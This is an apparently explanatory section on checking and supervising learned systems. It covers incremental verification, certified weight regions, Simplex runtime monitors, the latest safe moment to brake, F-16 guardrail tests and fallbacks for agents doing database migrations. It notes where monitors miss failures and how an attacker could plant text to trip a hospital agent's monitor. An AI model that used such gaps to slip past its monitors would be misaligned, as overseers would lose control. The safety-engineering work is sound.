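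### Reusing parts of an old proof

A branch-and-bound verifier splits a problem into parts and bounds the network's output on each. After the network is updated, the old bounds no longer hold, but the old splits are often still useful. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that starts from the old splits, drops those that helped little, and computes new bounds for the remaining parts. Poor splits can waste time but cannot make the result unsound, because IVAN computes every bound from the new weights.

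IVAN was tested on quantized networks with up to about 9,500 neurons. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for digit and photo classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The gain was smaller when quantization changed the weights more. For the image classifiers, total verification time fell by a factor of 1.9 to 4.4 with 16-bit weights, but only 1.3 to 2.0 with 8-bit weights. Easy problems took slightly longer with IVAN than from scratch.

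If only the last layer changes, a short calculation can show that the old splits are still sufficient. Suppose the old proof had a margin $m$ to spare, the inputs to the last layer never have length above $\eta$, and the property weighs the outputs by a vector $c$. Changing the last layer's weights by a total of $\delta$ shifts the result by at most $\|c\|\,\delta\,\eta$, so the old splits still work if

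$$\delta \le \frac{m}{\|c\|\,\eta} .$$

With $m = 0.5$, $\|c\| = 1$ and $\eta = 10$, the weights can change by up to 0.05.

A network may need to be verified again for a different set of inputs, even if the network itself hasn't changed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reuse earlier results. The verifier records combinations of active and inactive ReLUs for which it has proved that no input in the set violates the property. The same is true of any smaller set within the original one, so the verifier can skip those combinations there, which made it up to 1.9 times as fast. A larger set might contain an input that has one of these combinations and does violate the property, so the method doesn't help when a deployed system meets inputs outside the set its proof covered.

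Another method stores a region of values at a middle layer that the verifier has already proved safe. If a new problem's values at that layer fit inside the region, the verifier can skip the later layers. Suppose a network has seven equally expensive layers, the region is at layer 2, and storing and comparing regions adds 5% to the work. If 80% of problems fit, the total time falls to

$$1 + 0.05 - 0.8 \times \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.48$$

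of the original. If only 5% fit, it rises to 1.01. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that the share varies widely between networks and is sometimes too low for any gain. Their tool tries a few problems first and skips the method if it is unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as an earlier tool that also reused regions.

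These savings help people who already verify small networks and update them often. They don't make it possible to verify large language models, because a model that nobody could verify has no old proof to reuse.

### Updates inside a certified region

Before a developer updates a model, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a region of weights around the current ones and prove that every network in it meets the specification. The developer can then train the model on any data by any method, and the guarantee still holds as long as the weights end up inside the region.

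Suppose a model's output on some important input is $y = w_1 + 2w_2$, both weights are currently 1, and $y$ must be at least 2. If each weight can move by at most $\alpha$, the lowest possible output is $3 - 3\alpha$, so the largest safe $\alpha$ is one third. If fine-tuning proposes weights of 0.9 and 0.4, $y$ would be 1.7. The developer moves the second weight back to the edge of the safe range, at about 0.67, and $y$ becomes 2.23.

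For a real network, the method uses interval bounds with ranges for the weights instead of the inputs. These bounds loosen as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. The larger experiments changed only a final linear layer on top of a fixed image network or fixed text representations from a language model. The guarantee covers average accuracy on the original task, so it allows some wrong answers. It also doesn't protect against a hostile user of an open-weight model, who can move the weights outside the region.

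*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to agents that learn by trial and error. Engineers list the actions that could lead directly to danger, such as stepping into a hole in the game Frozen Lake, and the certified region contains only agents that never choose them. The guarantee assumes that the agent always takes the action it rates highest. It also covers only the original task, so the agent may still fall into holes that are in different places in the new task. The experiments used small grid worlds.

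### Runtime assurance

Engineers who can't prove anything useful about a complicated controller can leave it unproved and supervise it. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. It works in a loop:

1. The primary controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether a simpler backup controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
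3. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

When the payment gate refuses a payment, the money stays where it is, but a car keeps moving after a monitor rejects its next command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within the smaller set of states from which the backup controller can still stop it.

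The proof covers the monitor and the backup controller but assumes nothing about the primary controller, so engineers can retrain the primary controller without redoing the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this design as separating capability from authority. The backup controller can be much less capable than the primary one.

### The latest safe moment to brake

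Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$. After the monitor hands over control, the car keeps its speed for a reaction time $t$ and then slows down at a constant rate $a$. It stops after

$$D(v) = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} .$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the stopping distance is $10 + 40 = 50$ metres.

The monitor must intervene before the obstacle is 50 metres away, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds and the primary controller may speed up between checks. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², it could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.2 m/s before the next check, and would then need 50.9 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore leave the primary controller in charge only if the obstacle is at least 52.9 metres away.

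The invariant is that the car stays at least $D(v)$ from the obstacle while the primary controller is in charge. Suppose it holds now. If the check passes, the invariant will still hold at the next check, whatever the primary controller does. If the check fails, the backup controller brakes at once, and the invariant guarantees that the car stops in time. So the car never hits the obstacle if the invariant held at the start.

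The table shows what happens if the obstacle is 100 metres away at time zero and the car keeps a steady 20 m/s until the switch.

| Time of the switch | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 s | 52 m | The car stops 2 m short |
| 2.5 s | 50 m | The car stops just as it reaches the obstacle |
| 2.6 s | 48 m | It hits the obstacle at 16 km/h |
| 3.0 s | 40 m | It hits the obstacle at 36 km/h |

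The monitor described above switches at 2.4 seconds. But if the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 50 km/h. The proof was correct, but it assumed stronger braking than the car could achieve on the wet road. Engineers could always assume wet roads, but the monitor would then intervene at about 94 metres instead of 53, even on dry days. They could also measure the road's grip and let the monitor adjust, but the guarantee would then depend on the sensor.

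The backup controller needs a proof too. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) left a small race car's backup controller unverified because it was mainly testing the switching rule. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for an advance proof by checking the backup controller's behaviour while the system runs.

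Designers also have to decide when the backup controller should hand control back. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup controller in the original Simplex design kept control permanently once it took over. Their version retrains the neural network while the backup controller is in charge, and then returns control to the network. Switching back too readily can make a system alternate between controllers, while waiting too long reduces performance. A robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) had a dwell time of 12.45 seconds, which kept it in its cautious mode for long periods. Sharp turns also produced situations that the safety analysis had not covered, although the robot stayed within its limits.

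### Tests on fighter jets

US fighter jets already carry a system of this kind, Auto GCAS, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

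*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a newer system on a modified F-16. The system repeatedly predicts whether a level 180-degree turn from the current position would keep the jet within its limits. As the margin shrinks, it blends the pilot's commands with those for the turn instead of switching abruptly. In September 2024 the jet flew 14 tests over five flights, in which the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the jet stayed between them.

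Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, although the jet exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a *g*. In their mathematical model, capping the commanded acceleration also caps the actual acceleration, but the real aircraft responded with a slight delay and overshot. An overshoot this small is harmless if engineers set the limit with some margin, but they could not learn from a proof about the model how much margin the jet needed. A person also flew the aircraft in every test, so the results provide little evidence about how an AI pilot might push against the limits.

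A monitor can also miss failures. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, monitored a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator using a rule that it must keep detecting nearby pedestrians with high confidence. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures. The rule didn't forbid the other two, in which the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. False alarms also matter, because sudden braking on a clear road can cause a crash. The monitor raised none in 100 ordinary scenarios, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

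### A fallback for a general-purpose agent

A car can stop and an aircraft can return to level flight, but a general-purpose agent has no single state that is safe for every task. Even in driving, a fallback that avoids crashes can keep the car from completing its trip. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car whose faulty planner skipped required checkpoints or entered forbidden areas. The car completed 44% of its missions both with no monitor and with an ordinary Simplex monitor, which checked only for driving hazards. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still achievable raised this to 73%.

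Stopping some agents partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's appointments to a new database by copying the records, checking the copies against the originals, redirecting new bookings and then deleting the old database. If a monitor stops the agent halfway through redirecting the bookings, some appointments will be in one database and some in the other, and patients may be turned away. A better fallback than just stopping is a short, verified program that sends all bookings back to the old database and copies across any that the new one has received.

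That fallback works only until the agent deletes the old database, so the point just before deletion corresponds to the last safe moment to brake. Before allowing the deletion, the monitor should require proof that the copies match, and perhaps a person's approval. At every step, the monitor should allow an action only if a working fallback will exist afterwards. Some actions, such as sending an email, leave no fallback, so the monitor has to determine beforehand whether they are acceptable. Waiting for a person to decide may do harm if the task is urgent.

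Yang and Wang distinguish three kinds of fallback, which also suit agents: the system can stop, switch to a simpler substitute, or carry on with reduced abilities. *GURU* uses substitutes in engineering work, where a validated solver can take over a calculation from an AI agent. But nobody has a validated substitute for most of what people ask a general-purpose agent to do. Reducing an agent's permissions is easier but can prevent useful work. In the LeanGuard tests, read-only agents failed most of their harmless tasks.

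Attackers can also exploit a fallback. If stopping a hospital's agent delays treatment, someone can cause harm by planting text that trips the monitor. Designers therefore have to plan a fallback for each task and consider what happens if someone triggers it on purpose. They can do this for a database migration, but not for every request a user might type.

### Rechecking proofs as the state changes

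A proof about the current state can also go out of date within a fraction of a second. Suppose two payment agents share a daily limit of 100 dollars and have spent 60 between them. Each proposes a payment of 30 and proves that $60 + 30 \le 100$. Both proofs are valid, but if both payments go through, the total is 120.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* proposes tying each proof to the exact state it describes. Every component has a counter that goes up whenever its state changes, and a proof counts only if its premises still hold when the change it justifies takes effect. In the example, the first payment raises the total to 90 and advances the counter. The other agent's proof refers to the old total, so the agent has to try again, and this time it fails because $90 + 30 \le 100$ is false.

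In the full design, many copies of Lean would check proofs for different components. A parent component would accept a joint change only if each component involved accepted it and the combined result satisfied the parent's own rules. The system could also store every change with its proof so that auditors could recheck the history.

Part of this exists. Lean has checked a proof that a growing family of components keeps obeying its rules as long as each change comes with a proof. The rules can cover each component and its relation to its parent. A small working gate has also been built for components that inherit a numerical limit from their parent. If a change respects the limit, the gate releases it together with its proof. Otherwise, the gate leaves the state unchanged.

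The copies of Lean do not yet communicate with one another, and nobody has proved that a distributed version would follow the mathematical model. The model also leaves out crashes and tool calls that fail halfway. If a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, the recorded total will be too low, and the next proof will start from a false premise.
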